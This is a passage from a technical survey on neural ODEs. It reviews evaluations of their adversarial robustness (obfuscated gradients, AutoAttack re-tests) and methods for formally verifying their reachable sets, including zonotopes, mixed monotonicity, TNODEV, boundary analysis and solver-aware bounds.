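*Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2020) introduced SONet, a network that at first seemed robust. It is built from ODE blocks with skew-symmetric weights, meaning that in each block one weight matrix is the negative transpose of the other. In a linear system, such weights rotate the state and leave distances unchanged, so m is zero. For the nonlinear block, the paper's stability proof relies on the Jacobian's eigenvalues having negative real parts. Differences can still grow under that condition, as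 they do in the two-dimensional example above, where both eigenvalues are −1.

They trained the networks on ordinary CIFAR10 images and compared them with a ten-layer ResNet trained by TRADES, a standard method that includes adversarial examples in training. SOBlock is a ResNet in which only the first layer is a stabilised ODE block. All the attacks in the table change each pixel by at most 0.031 (about 8/255).

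| Model | No attack | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
| ResNet with TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

Both ODE networks are more accurate than the adversarially trained ResNet without an attack and under PGD with 20 steps. Under two other attacks, the ResNet is more accurate. The Carlini–Wagner attack (CW) uses gradients of a different loss, based on the gap between class scores. SPSA does not compute gradients and instead estimates slopes from the model's outputs at random nearby points.

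Huang and colleagues then tested different solvers on a larger network. With one fixed step of Euler's method or RK4, robust accuracy under PGD was 0% for both SOBlock and a plain neural ODE. With the adaptive Dormand–Prince solver at a tolerance of 0.1, it was 71.20% for SOBlock and 42.69% for the plain model. Tightening the tolerance to 0.001 lowered these to 63.87% and 36.19%. With 1,000 attack steps, the plain model's accuracy at the looser tolerance fell to 13.14%.

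Researchers have concluded that adaptive step sizes hide useful gradients. An adaptive solver chooses its steps according to the input, so the input affects the output through both the vector field and the choice of steps. A gradient can miss the effect of the steps. Suppose a solver for dx/dt = −x over 0.5 units of time takes one Euler step when x is below 1 and two when it is above. The output jumps from 0.5 to 0.5625 as x passes 1, but the slopes on either side, 0.5 and 0.5625, don't reflect the jump. Looser tolerances make such jumps larger, which fits the pattern in their results.

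The experiments support the conclusion about robustness better than they support the explanation. The fixed-step models took a single step, which also made them different networks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of adaptivity. CW differentiates through the same adaptive solver as PGD and still succeeds, so PGD's weakness is probably also due in part to its loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a model is very confident. Adaptive steps also can't explain the results of Yan and colleagues, who used a fixed step. They tested only FGSM and PGD, so it is unknown whether the robustness advantage they found would hold under stronger attacks.

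The choice of solver matters even without adaptive steps. *Meta-Solver for Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2021) reports that changing the parameters within a single family of Runge–Kutta methods changed both ordinary and robust accuracy. Any robustness figure for a neural ODE therefore applies to the vector field and solver used to measure it.

### Later defences and stronger tests

Defences in other kinds of network had failed in the same way, and *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) describes how this led to a standard test, AutoAttack. Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020. It runs several different attacks and has no settings for the tester to adjust.

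In *Stable Neural ODE with Lyapunov-Stable Equilibrium Points for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, Kang, Song and colleagues (2021) train the vector field of their model, SODEF, so that the features of each training image sit at a stable equilibrium, a resting point to which nearby trajectories return. A small disturbance should then die out as the ODE is solved. They added such an ODE layer to a network with a robust accuracy of 66.56% and reported 71.28% under AutoAttack.

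*Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022) independently re-tested this model, with less favourable results. It removed the ODE layer so that the gradients were easy to follow, attacked the remaining network, and fed the resulting images to the full model. Accuracy fell to 65.02%, or to 64.20% when an image counted as lost if either this attack or AutoAttack succeeded. The ODE layer had made the model slightly less robust, which AutoAttack alone had not revealed.

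Luo and colleagues compared several neural ODEs on the same data in 2025. Each model used a ResNet-18 to extract features, then passed them through a small ODE whose vector field was a two-layer network. On CIFAR10, accuracy averaged over five gradient attacks at two sizes was 40.76% for the plain neural ODE and 40.26% for the ResNet-18 alone. On CIFAR100 the ResNet was slightly ahead, at 18.37% against 17.90%. These results show that adding a neural ODE to an ordinary network gives almost no protection by itself. They do not rule out a benefit in networks that rely more on the ODE, which here held only about 0.2 million of the model's 11.4 million weights.

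Models trained for stability did better under these gradient attacks. LyaNet, which trains with a loss that pushes each trajectory towards its correct class, averaged 50.19% on CIFAR10, and the team's own Zubov-Net 57.12%. Zubov-Net also learns the shape of each class's basin. Under AutoAttack these gains mostly disappeared:

| Model on CIFAR10, changes up to 16/255 | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
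| LyaNet | 55.16% | 4.32% |
| Zubov-Net | 59.37% | 6.84% |

Under AutoAttack at 16/255, three networks trained on adversarial examples scored between 12.25% and 25.13%, and Zubov-Net combined with TRADES scored 25.81%. Low scores are expected because the attack is twice the usual size. The PGD scores are surprisingly high. Doubling the attack size from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered LyaNet's accuracy by only 0.07 points, and the undefended ResNet-18 kept 51.97% at 16/255, although single-step FGSM cut it to 30.99%. PGD takes repeated steps, so it should lower accuracy at least as much as FGSM. It was therefore probably too weak in these experiments, for ordinary networks as well as neural ODEs.

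Stronger stability did not improve robustness either. When Luo and colleagues changed their loss to allow a faster approach to the equilibrium, the average pull toward it doubled, but accuracy fell from 90.74% to 89.81% on clean images and from 65.72% to 64.33% on disturbed ones.

An attack can only prove that a model fails on some input. If it finds no failure, the model may be robust or the attack may be weak, and for neural ODEs the attack has often been weak. Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, take this history as a reason to prove robustness for every input in a set, which requires bounding all the trajectories that start in that set.

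## Bounding the outputs for a whole set of inputs

A proof of robustness starts from a set of inputs, such as every version of a picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε, or all the starting levels of a drug that a blood test cannot tell apart. The user also chooses a *safe set* of acceptable outputs. For a classifier, these are the outputs that give the correct class the highest score. Verification means determining whether every input in the first set produces an output in the safe set.

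### Reachable sets and over-approximations

The *reachable set* at time t consists of all the states that trajectories from the input set occupy at that time. The *reachable tube* consists of all the states they occupy at any time from 0 to T. Checking a classifier's labels requires only the reachable set at time T, but checking that a car never leaves its lane requires the whole tube.

Suppose the drug model dx/dt = −x can start from any level between 0.9 and 1.1. The reachable set at time 1 is the interval from 0.331 to 0.405, and the tube from time 0 to time 1 covers 0.331 to 1.1. For a neural vector field, no formula gives these sets, so verification tools compute an *over-approximation*, a larger set that provably contains the reachable set.

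If the drug level must be above 0.3 at time 1, an over-approximation from 0.31 to 0.42 proves that it is. An over-approximation from 0.28 to 0.45 is inconclusive, because part of the interval is unsafe and the over-approximation doesn't show whether any trajectory reaches that part. A *sound* tool never reports a false property as proved, but it can return "unknown" for a model that is safe. The looser the over-approximation, the more often this happens.

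A simulation, like an attack, can refute the property, but no finite batch of simulations can prove it for a whole set of inputs (Xie and Alanwar, 2026, *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*). For example, suppose the two-basin equation dx/dt = x − x³ must give a positive output at time 5 for every input from −0.0001 to 1. Every negative input fails, but a thousand random samples would include none of them about nine times in ten.

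Solving from the two ends of the interval would be enough in this one-dimensional case, but the same method doesn't work in higher dimensions. The set of allowed changes to an MNIST image is a box with 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and even testing every corner would not prove anything about the points in between.

### The wrapping effect

The simplest over-approximation is a box, which consists of a lower and an upper bound for each coordinate. Boxes are quick to compute with, but their sides are always parallel to the axes, and many vector fields rotate the states. Consider

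dx₁/dt = −x₂ and dx₂/dt = x₁

This field rotates the plane around the origin and completes a full turn at time 2π. A square of inputs rotates with it, keeps its size, and returns exactly to its starting position.

Now suppose a tool follows the square in steps of 45° and encloses each result in an upright box. After the first step the square stands on one corner, and the upright box around it is √2 times as wide. The tool keeps only the box, so it has to carry the whole box forward, including the parts that no trajectory reaches. Each further step widens the box by √2 again, and after eight steps, one full turn, it is 16 times as wide as the square.

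Shorter steps make this worse. A step through an angle φ of up to 90° multiplies the width by cos φ + sin φ:

| Angle of each step | Steps in a full turn | Final width, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 1 |
| 45° | 8 | 16 |
| 30° | 12 | 42 |
| 10° | 36 | 199 |
| 1° | 360 | 480 |
| Limit of ever shorter steps | | 535 |

With steps of 90°, the square is upright again after every step, so the box fits exactly. For a very small angle φ in radians, the factor is about 1 + φ. The product of these factors over a full turn approaches e^(2π), about 535, as the steps get smaller.

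Researchers call this accumulation of error the *wrapping effect*. It especially affects neural ODEs because tools usually need many short steps to follow a nonlinear field accurately. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) describes the same difficulty in robotics, where errors compound rapidly when a tool combines bounds for a neural network with bounds for the system the network controls.

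### Splitting the input set

A smaller input set gives a smaller box, so a tool can cut the input set into cells, bound each cell separately and check that every box is safe. Suppose the square has sides of length 1 and the tool cuts it into k × k cells. With very short steps, the final box for each cell has sides of 535/k and extends past the true outputs by about 267/k in each direction. To reduce this overshoot to 0.1, k must be about 2,670, or about seven million cells.

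The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Halving the range of every coordinate once gives four cells in two dimensions, 4,096 in twelve, and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Splitting is therefore practical for small systems, or for larger ones in which only a few coordinates need splitting.

### Zonotopes and star sets

Another way to reduce wrapping is to use shapes that can rotate. A *zonotope* is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding vectors called generators, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. A square with sides of length 1 has the generators (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). To rotate the square by 45°, a tool rotates the generators, which become (0.354, 0.354) and (−0.354, 0.354). These describe the tilted square exactly, and after eight such rotations the square is back in its original position at its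 original size.

The same works for any linear equation, because a linear map of a zonotope is another zonotope. Nonlinear fields take more work. CORA, a widely used reachability library, handles them in short time steps, roughly as follows:

1. Find a box that contains all the trajectories during the step.
2. Replace the vector field by a linear function or another polynomial, and bound the error of this replacement over the box.
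3. Move the zonotope with the simpler function and add the error bound to the result as extra generators.

The box in the first step can start as a guess, because a simple calculation can confirm it. For dx/dt = −x, with starting values from 0.9 to 1.1 and a step of 0.1, we can guess that x stays between 0.7 and 1.2. Under this guess, the rate of change is between −1.2 and −0.7, so x can fall by at most 0.12 and cannot rise. This keeps x between 0.78 and 1.1. That interval lies inside the guess, which proves that the guess is right for the whole step.

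The extra generators accumulate from step to step, so tools merge small ones into a box to keep the computation manageable. This brings back some wrapping. *Polynomial zonotopes* also allow products of the multipliers, so they can describe curved sets. For example, the points (α, α²) trace an arc of a parabola as the multiplier α varies.

The replacement in the second step usually comes from a Taylor expansion around the centre of the set. It is very accurate near the centre but can fail badly across a wide set. Xie and Alanwar show that raising the degree of the expansion cannot always fix this. For example, the Taylor series of the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)) around 0 converges only for inputs less than π away, and beyond that a higher degree makes the error larger. They instead fit Chebyshev polynomials to the whole interval. For the function 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, the degree-10 Taylor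 bounds are 30 million times as wide as the true range, and the Chebyshev bounds are 1.3 times as wide. Their work concerns neural controllers and classifiers, but many neural ODEs use the same activation functions.

When a network combines an ODE with ordinary layers, ReLU units can flatten part of the set, because they output zero for every negative input. The result is generally not a zonotope. A *star set* can describe it because it also allows linear inequalities on its multipliers. For example, if the input x of a ReLU unit lies between −1 and 1, the output y satisfies y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ (x + 1)/2. These inequalities preserve most of the relationship between x and y, while a box would keep only y's range, from 0 to 1.

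In *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022) combined these methods in a tool called NNVODE. It bounds the outputs of each layer in turn, using star sets for ordinary layers and linear ODE blocks, and CORA's zonotopes for nonlinear ODE blocks. The team later built it into NNV 2.0, a general verifier for neural networks.

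The table compares how many seconds NNVODE and three other reachability tools took to bound the trajectories from one small input set, with a limit of two hours. GoTube gives only a probabilistic guarantee.

| System | Coordinates | Flow* | GoTube | JuliaReach | NNVODE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 4.0 | No result | 10.2 | 8.0 |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | No result | 106.4 | 58.9 | 47.4 |
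| Network with a resting point | 5 | No result | 140.2 | 28.4 | 7.5 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 12 | No result | 3,065.7 | 35.5 | 834.7 |

JuliaReach was 24 times as fast as NNVODE on the cart and pole, and it gave the tightest sets on every system except the linear spiral. The researchers tried only three to five settings for each tool and say they are not experts in all the tools, so modest differences may not mean much.

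Nonlinearity and extra coordinates affect the time needed to compute bounds much more than the choice of tool does. In a car-following problem, a learned linear model of the cars took 0.86 seconds to bound, and a learned nonlinear model took 998.7 seconds. For a neural ODE model of a damped oscillator, the fastest method in NNVODE took 34 seconds without extra coordinates, 146 with one and 441 with two. The three other methods ran out of time with two extra coordinates. Adding coordinates, called augmentation, makes a neural ODE more expressive and often easier to train, but also harder to verify.

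### Interval bounds by mixed monotonicity

*Mixed monotonicity* is a faster method, which keeps boxes but avoids re-enclosing the set after every step. It turns the bounds themselves into a differential equation. To find the lowest possible value of one coordinate, it assumes that every other coordinate takes whichever of its own bounds pushes that coordinate down the most. Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2026), in *TNODEV*, carry this out in three steps:

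1. Compute a rough over-approximation of the reachable tube with CORA. Use it to bound every entry of the Jacobian ∂f/∂x.
2. Build a *decomposition function* g(x, x̂) that equals f(x) when x̂ = x. For the rate of each coordinate, g must increase with the other coordinates of x and decrease with those of x̂.
3. Solve dx/dt = g(x, x̂) and dx̂/dt = g(x̂, x) together, starting from the lower and upper corners of the input box. At time T, x and x̂ are the lower and upper corners of a box that contains every output.

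If some coordinate xⱼ can push a rate either up or down, step 2 needs a correction. For example, if the Jacobian entry lies between −1 and 3, then f + xⱼ never decreases as xⱼ increases, so the method uses f(x) + xⱼ − x̂ⱼ, which has the required properties. The correction lowers the lower bound and raises the upper one, so it widens the box.

The resulting box can be the smallest one that contains the outputs. This happens for dx₁/dt = −x₁ + 10x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂, with both inputs between 0 and 0.1. Increasing x₂ can only increase x₁, so g is f and the bounds are two ordinary trajectories. At time 1 they give a range of 0 to 0.405 for x₁ and 0 to 0.037 for x₂.

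The same method does badly on the rotating field. Because x₂ pushes x₁ down and x₁ pushes x₂ up, each side of the box widens at a rate equal to the width of the other. A square box grows as e^t and is 535 times as wide after a full turn. The method uses one larger solve instead of many small steps, but the growth is the same as in the limit of the table.

Sayed and colleagues measured this trade-off and compared their results with one run each of NNV 2.0 and CORA. The width in the table is the side of a cube (a square for a two-dimensional system) with the same volume as the computed set and as many dimensions as the system.

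| System and tool | Width | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear spiral, mixed monotonicity | 2.031 | 0.30 |
| Nonlinear spiral, NNV 2.0 | 0.507 | 4.20 |
| Nonlinear spiral, CORA | 0.467 | 24.99 |
| Network with a resting point, mixed monotonicity | 0.030 | 0.32 |
| Network with a resting point, NNV 2.0 | 0.040 | 2.16 |
| Network with a resting point, CORA | 0.022 | 12.34 |

The spiral rotates its inputs, and the box is four times as wide as the other sets. The five-dimensional network rotates its inputs much less, so the box is competitive with the other sets.

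### Following only the boundary

*Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) can check only the boundary of the input set because the exact flow of a plain neural ODE is a homeomorphism. If every input on the boundary ends in the safe set, so does every input inside, as long as the safe set has no holes. If it has a hole, the boundary of the reachable set could surround the hole while staying in the safe set, and some interior inputs would then end in the hole.

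For the rotating square, splitting only the edge would bring the overshoot down to 0.1 with about 5,400 pieces, compared with seven million cells for the whole square. The saving was smaller in Liang and colleagues' experiments, where they bounded a nonlinear spiral with CORA and kept splitting until the proof succeeded. The whole square needed 49 cells and 1,856 seconds, including the failed attempts with fewer cells, and its edge needed 16 pieces and 516 seconds.

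On the 12-dimensional cart and pole, CORA could not prove the property for the whole input set without splitting. It succeeded in about 7,400 seconds when it used only the set's boundary, again without splitting. The input set was tiny, with each coordinate within 0.001 of its central value.

With this method, the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the dimension. A box in n dimensions has 2n faces, each with n − 1 dimensions, so cutting every side into k parts gives 2n · k^(n−1) pieces on the boundary and kⁿ cells in the whole box. The boundary has fewer pieces only when k is greater than 2n, which is 4 for the spiral and 24 for the cart and pole. The timings for the spiral are consistent with this. Analyzing the boundary took nine times as long as analyzing the whole input set at k = 1, and about as long at k = 4.

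### Bounds that hold with a stated probability

*On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (Gruenbacher, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) treats reachability as a search for the worst input. Its method, Stochastic Lagrangian Reachability (SLR), starts from a ball of inputs and follows the trajectory from the ball's centre. For each time of interest, it estimates the largest distance between this trajectory and any other that starts in the ball. That distance is the radius of an ellipsoid that contains the reachable set.

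The worst input lies on the surface of the ball, again because the flow is a homeomorphism. SLR picks random points on the surface and uses gradient descent to move from each towards a nearby input whose trajectory ends farther from the centre. It then uses a Lipschitz constant to rule out a region around each point it has tried. Suppose the largest final distance from the centre found so far is 1.2 and the user accepts a margin of 10%, so the bound is 1.32. If the trajectory from one sampled point ends at a distance of 1.0, and this distance changes by at most 4 per unit of movement on the surface, then no point within (1.32 − 1.0)/4 = 0.08 of the sampled point can exceed the bound. The search ends when the probability that one of these regions contains the worst input reaches the level the user requires.

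SLR computes the ellipsoid for each time directly from the original ball, so errors do not build up from one time to the next as they do with wrapping. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% takes only about 2.3 times as many samples. The main obstacle is dimension, because the regions cover a smaller share of the surface as the dimension grows. If they have a tenth of the ball's radius, each extra dimension multiplies the number of samples needed by about ten. GoTube, which the same group developed from SLR, handles longer time spans. In NNVODE's comparison, however, it was the slowest of the tools that finished the nonlinear tests, and its sets were usually the largest.

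The stated probability refers to the random samples in a run, not to the inputs. At 99% confidence, up to one run in a hundred may return a bound that is too small, and that bound could be wrong for many inputs. Sayed and colleagues consider such guarantees suitable for monitoring a system while it runs, but not for safety-critical uses, where they find any chance of missing an unsafe trajectory unacceptable.

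### Falsify, bound and split

Before 2026, tools for neural ODEs computed one over-approximation for each question and stopped there. If it was too loose, the answer stayed unknown. Verifiers for ordinary networks had long combined a search for counterexamples with repeated splitting, and Sayed and colleagues brought this combination to neural ODEs in June 2026 with their tool TNODEV:

1. *Falsify.* TNODEV solves the equation from the corners and the centre of the input box and from random points inside it. If any output is unsafe, it reports that input as a counterexample and stops.
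2. *Bound.* Otherwise it computes a box around the outputs by mixed monotonicity. If the box lies in the safe set, the property is proved.
3. *Split.* If not, it cuts the input box in two along one coordinate and bounds each half. It repeats this for every cell that is still undecided, working on many cells in parallel.

The tool returns "safe" when every cell has passed and "unknown" when it reaches its limit, which was 5,000 rounds or two hours in the experiments. Mixed monotonicity suits this loop because each bound is quick to compute.

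The tool has three rules for choosing the coordinate to cut. The simplest cuts the widest side. The sensitivity rule multiplies each side's width by the largest effect its coordinate can have on the vector field, and cuts the side with the highest product. The trial rule shifts the cell slightly along each coordinate, recomputes the output box, and cuts along the coordinate where the shift changes the box's width most. Each cut therefore requires computing one extra output box per coordinate.

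The researchers tried each rule on six problems. The table gives the number of cells in the finished proof and the total time.

| Problem | Coordinates | Widest side | Sensitivity | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear spiral | 2 | 16 cells, 6.8 s | 15 cells, 6.5 s | Unknown |
| Nonlinear spiral | 2 | 3 cells, 15.6 s | 2 cells, 10.8 s | 6 cells, 47.0 s |
| Network with a resting point | 5 | 9 cells, 53.8 s | 5 cells, 34.5 s | 2 cells, 53.8 s |
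| Car following, linear | 8 | 8 cells, 4.8 min | 4 cells, 2.7 min | Unknown |
| Car following, nonlinear | 8 | 21 cells, 20.0 min | 19 cells, 29.6 min | Unknown |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 12 | 1,019 cells, 2.7 min | 32 cells, 56 s | Unknown |

Fourteen of the 18 runs ended in a proof. All four failures came from the trial rule, and TNODEV proved all six properties with each of the other two rules, so the number of proofs mostly reflects the choice of rule. For the cart and pole, halving all 12 coordinates would give 4,096 cells, but the sensitivity rule needed only 32 because it left most coordinates uncut.

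The problems are small, and the team designed some of them to suit the loop. It chose the safe sets for the spirals, and it widened the range of speeds in the car-following problem because the standard range needed no splitting. In the cart-and-pole problem, the starting states were all within 0.0001 of a single state. The team did not test whether the tighter sets from NNV 2.0 would have proved the same properties without splitting. The experiments therefore show that splitting can make up for loose boxes in up to 12 dimensions, but they don't establish that fast boxes with splitting are better than one slow, tight bound.

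### What the image results cover

The largest verified models are classifiers for MNIST digits. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues tested six of them in 2022, using 50 random images for each kind of change to the pixels. When every pixel could change by up to 2 of its 255 brightness levels, they proved that the label stayed the same for between 86% and 100% of the images. Verifying the largest model took 29 minutes per image. When 80 pixels could change by up to 25.5 levels, they proved that the label stayed the same for 78% of the images with the smallest convolutional model and at least 96% with the others.

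Sayed and colleagues compared TNODEV with NNV 2.0 on two of the convolutional models. They tested the first 50 MNIST test images and allowed every pixel to change by up to ε = 0.5/255. Neither tool split the input set.

| Model and tool | Images proved, of 50 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Small model (676 coordinates), NNV 2.0 | 49 | 10.83 |
| Small model, TNODEV | 29 | 2.20 |
| Medium model (1,690 coordinates), NNV 2.0 | 50 | 166.4 |
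| Medium model, TNODEV | 30 | 0.83 |

TNODEV was 5 times as fast on the small model and 200 times as fast on the medium one, but it verified about 20 fewer images on each. At ε = 1/255, it verified one of 50 images on each model, while Manzanas Lopez and colleagues had verified 48 and 50 at the same ε on their own samples.

These changes are very small. A standard digital picture stores each pixel's brightness as a whole number of levels, so a change of half a level cannot turn one stored picture into another. The MNIST attacks of Yan and colleagues changed pixels by up to about 51 and 77 levels.

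The ODE blocks in all six models are also unusual because their equations are linear, dx/dt = Ax + b. The solution at time T therefore has an exact formula, x(T) = Mx(0) + c, where a program computes the matrix M and the vector c only once. Applying this map to a star set gives exactly another star set, which is why NNV 2.0 does so well. TNODEV also used the formula, but it enclosed the result in a box.

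A box loses the relationships between outputs. Suppose two outputs both equal x₁ + x₂, and each input lies between 0 and 0.1. Each output then lies between 0 and 0.2, and their difference is always zero, but the box allows a difference of up to 0.2 either way. A classifier depends on these differences because it compares scores. In the MNIST models, the total width of the boxes was seven to eight times as large after the ODE block as before it.

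TNODEV's usual method, mixed monotonicity, did not verify any images when every pixel could change. When only one pixel could change, it verified individual images but took about 26 minutes for each. Sayed and colleagues attribute the failure to wrapping in a large system where nearly all coordinates affect one another.

In the two models that TNODEV and NNV 2.0 shared, the linear ODE block feeds directly into a linear output layer. Two linear maps in a row can be combined into one, so the exact flow and the output layer are equivalent to a single ordinary layer. These classifiers compute the same functions as convolutional networks without an ODE, so verifying them shows little about a nonlinear neural ODE with hundreds of coordinates. The nonlinear systems in these comparisons had at most 12 coordinates.

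Work from robotics may raise that number. Shen and Chou (2026), in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics*, describe DiffReach, which bounds many sets at once on a graphics card. It follows each set through time with Taylor polynomials plus an error interval, and bounds neural networks with CROWN, which works backwards through the layers to find linear upper and lower bounds. To keep the computation small, it restricts the polynomials to a fixed, nearly linear form, so the memory for one set grows only with the square of the number of coordinates.

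Because the whole computation is differentiable, training can also penalise large reachable sets, which steers the model towards a vector field that is easier to bound. Shen and Chou tested the system on robots that push objects and on quadrotor drones, with up to 72 coordinates. In their method, the model of the robot can be a learned neural ODE, handwritten equations or a network that predicts in discrete steps, so the 72-coordinate model was not necessarily a neural ODE.

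## Verifying the solver's computation as well as the equation

Tools such as CORA and NNV 2.0 bound the exact flow, but users see a solver's output. For the drug model dx/dt = −x with starting levels between 0.9 and 1.1, a reachability tool can prove that the level is above 0.3 at time 1, because the exact levels run from 0.331 to 0.405. But four Euler steps give levels from 0.285 to 0.348, and the computed level is below 0.3 for every starting level below about 0.948.

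A proof about the exact flow also holds for the computed levels if the solver's error is smaller than the proof's margin. Here the exact flow stays above the limit of 0.3 by at least 0.031. Ten Euler steps have an error of at most 0.021 over this input set, so the computed levels also stay above 0.3. With four steps the error can reach 0.057, which is larger than the margin. Applying the proof to the solver's output therefore requires a bound on the total error for every input in the set, which an adaptive solver's tolerance does not provide.

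An adaptive solver also has no single list of operations to check, because even a small interval of inputs can produce infinitely many step sequences. For example, the solver that compares Euler's estimate with the estimate from the average rate, at a tolerance of 0.01, accepts a first step of 0.1 for every starting level x between 0.9 and 1.1. It then sets the next step to √(0.02/x), which can be anywhere between 0.135 and 0.149. After two steps the solver can be at any time between 0.235 and 0.249, and the third step varies continuously as well.

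### Fixing the steps and unrolling the solver

The simplest remedy is to use a fixed-step solver instead of an adaptive one. Zeqiri and colleagues point out that the neural ODE can then be unrolled into an ordinary neural network and checked with a verifier for such networks. The proof applies directly to the computed model, so it needs no separate bound on the solver's error.

The unrolled network can be very deep. Ten steps of the Dormand–Prince method, with six evaluations each, give 60 copies of the vector field, and bounds tend to loosen with every layer. On the drug model with Euler steps of 0.25, for example, interval arithmetic bounds x and −0.25x separately and then adds the results, so one step turns the range 0.9 to 1.1 into 0.625 to 0.875, when the true range is 0.675 to 0.825. After four steps it gives 0.07 to 0.56, when the true range is 0.285 to 0.348. Bounds that are linear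 functions of the input avoid this loss here because they combine x − 0.25x into 0.75x, but they lose precision wherever an activation function is nonlinear over its input range.

The proof also holds for only one step length. Ott and colleagues found models whose accuracy dropped sharply with shorter steps, so a certificate for one step length cannot be relied on for another. *Learning to evolve by matching velocities* (2026) gives conditions under which a learned neural ODE keeps a prescribed accuracy at every step length below some threshold. The threshold depends on the order p of the solver, and the theorem requires an activation function with p continuous derivatives, which excludes ReLU.

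If the model controls a physical system, the fixed-step network only approximates continuous motion, and the proof has to account for the approximation error. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2026) does this for connected systems that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states. It replaces the continuous equations with Euler steps so that network verifiers can handle them, then tightens the conditions to allow for the discretisation error. It also allows for the learned model's error, starting from the largest error seen in a data set, which requires an assumption about the states between the data points.

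### Transferring a proof to or from a residual network

Instead of unrolling the solver, Sayed, Meyer and Ghazel (2025), in *Bridging Neural ODE and ResNet*, bound the distance between a neural ODE and the residual network that takes one Euler step of length 1. For an input u, the ODE dx/dt = f(x) returns x(1), and the network returns u + f(u). Taylor's theorem with a remainder gives

x(1) = u + f(u) + ½ x″(t*)

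for some unknown time t* between 0 and 1. By the chain rule, x″ = f′(x) f(x), where f′ is the Jacobian of the vector field. The error is therefore

ε(u) = ½ f′(x(t*)) f(x(t*))

The state x(t*) lies somewhere in the reachable tube, so a bound on this expression over the whole tube also bounds the error. To verify the neural ODE through the network, the method works as follows:

1. Compute an over-approximation of the neural ODE's reachable tube from time 0 to 1.
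2. Bound ½ f′(x) f(x) over the tube. The result is the error set.
3. Bound the outputs of the residual network for the input set.
4. Add the error set to those outputs. If the enlarged set lies in the safe set, the neural ODE is safe.

To verify the network through the ODE, the method bounds the ODE's outputs and adds the negative of the error set.

For dx/dt = −x with starting levels between 0.9 and 1.1, the expression is x/2 and the tube runs from 0.331 to 1.1, so the error lies between 0.166 and 0.55. The network returns u − u = 0 for every input, so the method concludes that the ODE's output lies between 0.166 and 0.55. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that the level stays above 0.3.

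With several coordinates, the derivation needs a small correction, because each coordinate has its own t*. One example is the field that rotates the plane, starting from (1, 0). Along the whole trajectory, ½ f′(x) f(x) has length 0.5, but the actual error is (−0.460, −0.159), which has length 0.486. So the error need not equal any value of the formula. It does lie inside the smallest box containing those values, and Sayed and colleagues use such a box, so their result remains sound.

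The method assumes that f is smooth and doesn't depend on time, and that the output is the state at time 1. The team expects the method to work for ReLU networks too, because the argument needs only bounded derivatives, but did not work out that case.

They tested it on the five-dimensional network with a resting point, using CORA for the bounds. The largest possible error in any coordinate was 0.064. The bound of Sander and colleagues is larger by a factor of (e^L − 1)/L, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. Here L is 3.62, so the factor is about 10 and the bound is 0.64. The team could prove the safety property in both directions with the smaller error set but not with the larger bound. Some simulated outputs of the ODE fell outside the set computed for the network, so a proof about the network alone would not have covered the ODE.

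Sayed (2026), in *Formal Verification of Neural ODE for Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the new bound as about 16 million times smaller than the earlier one. That figure compares volumes in five dimensions, so it corresponds to a factor of about 28 per coordinate. The comparison also favours the new method because the factor (e^L − 1)/L allows for early errors growing in later steps, and a network with one step has no later steps.

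The error set grows quickly as the vector field gets stronger, because the formula multiplies the field by its own derivative. For dx/dt = −5x and the same starting levels, the true outputs lie between 0.006 and 0.008, but the method gives a range from −4.3 to 10.2. Shorter steps shrink the gap, but a method that covers many steps would have to track each step's error through all the later steps.

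It is also unclear how much computation the method saves in practice. Both directions start by computing the ODE's reachable tube, which is the hard part of verifying the ODE directly, and the final part of the tube already bounds the ODE's outputs. The method is more useful for showing how far apart the two models can be than for reducing computation. It does not cover a typical neural ODE in use, whose solver takes many steps of varying length.

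### Restricting an adaptive solver to a grid

GAINS, the framework that Zeqiri and colleagues published in 2023, keeps the steps adaptive but allows only a limited choice of lengths. Its *controlled adaptive solver* computes the same error ratio δ as an ordinary adaptive solver, then does one of three things:

- If δ is at most α^(−p), it accepts the step and multiplies the next step by α.
- If δ is larger than that but at most 1, it accepts the step and keeps the length.
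- If δ is above 1, it rejects the step, divides the length by α and tries again.

The factor α is a whole number, 2 in the experiments, and the error estimate scales as the step length to the power p. With α = 2 and p = 2, doubling the step quadruples the estimate, so the solver doubles the step only when δ is at most a quarter.

On the drug model with a tolerance of 0.01, a first step of 0.125 gives δ = 0.78x. For starting levels between 0.9 and 1.1, δ is between 0.70 and 0.86, so the solver keeps this step length. It would double the step only from a level below 0.32, and no computed trajectory gets that low before the last step. The solver therefore takes the same eight steps for every input. These steps multiply the starting level by 0.369, so the computed outputs lie between 0.332 and 0.406, which proves that the computed level stays above 0.3.

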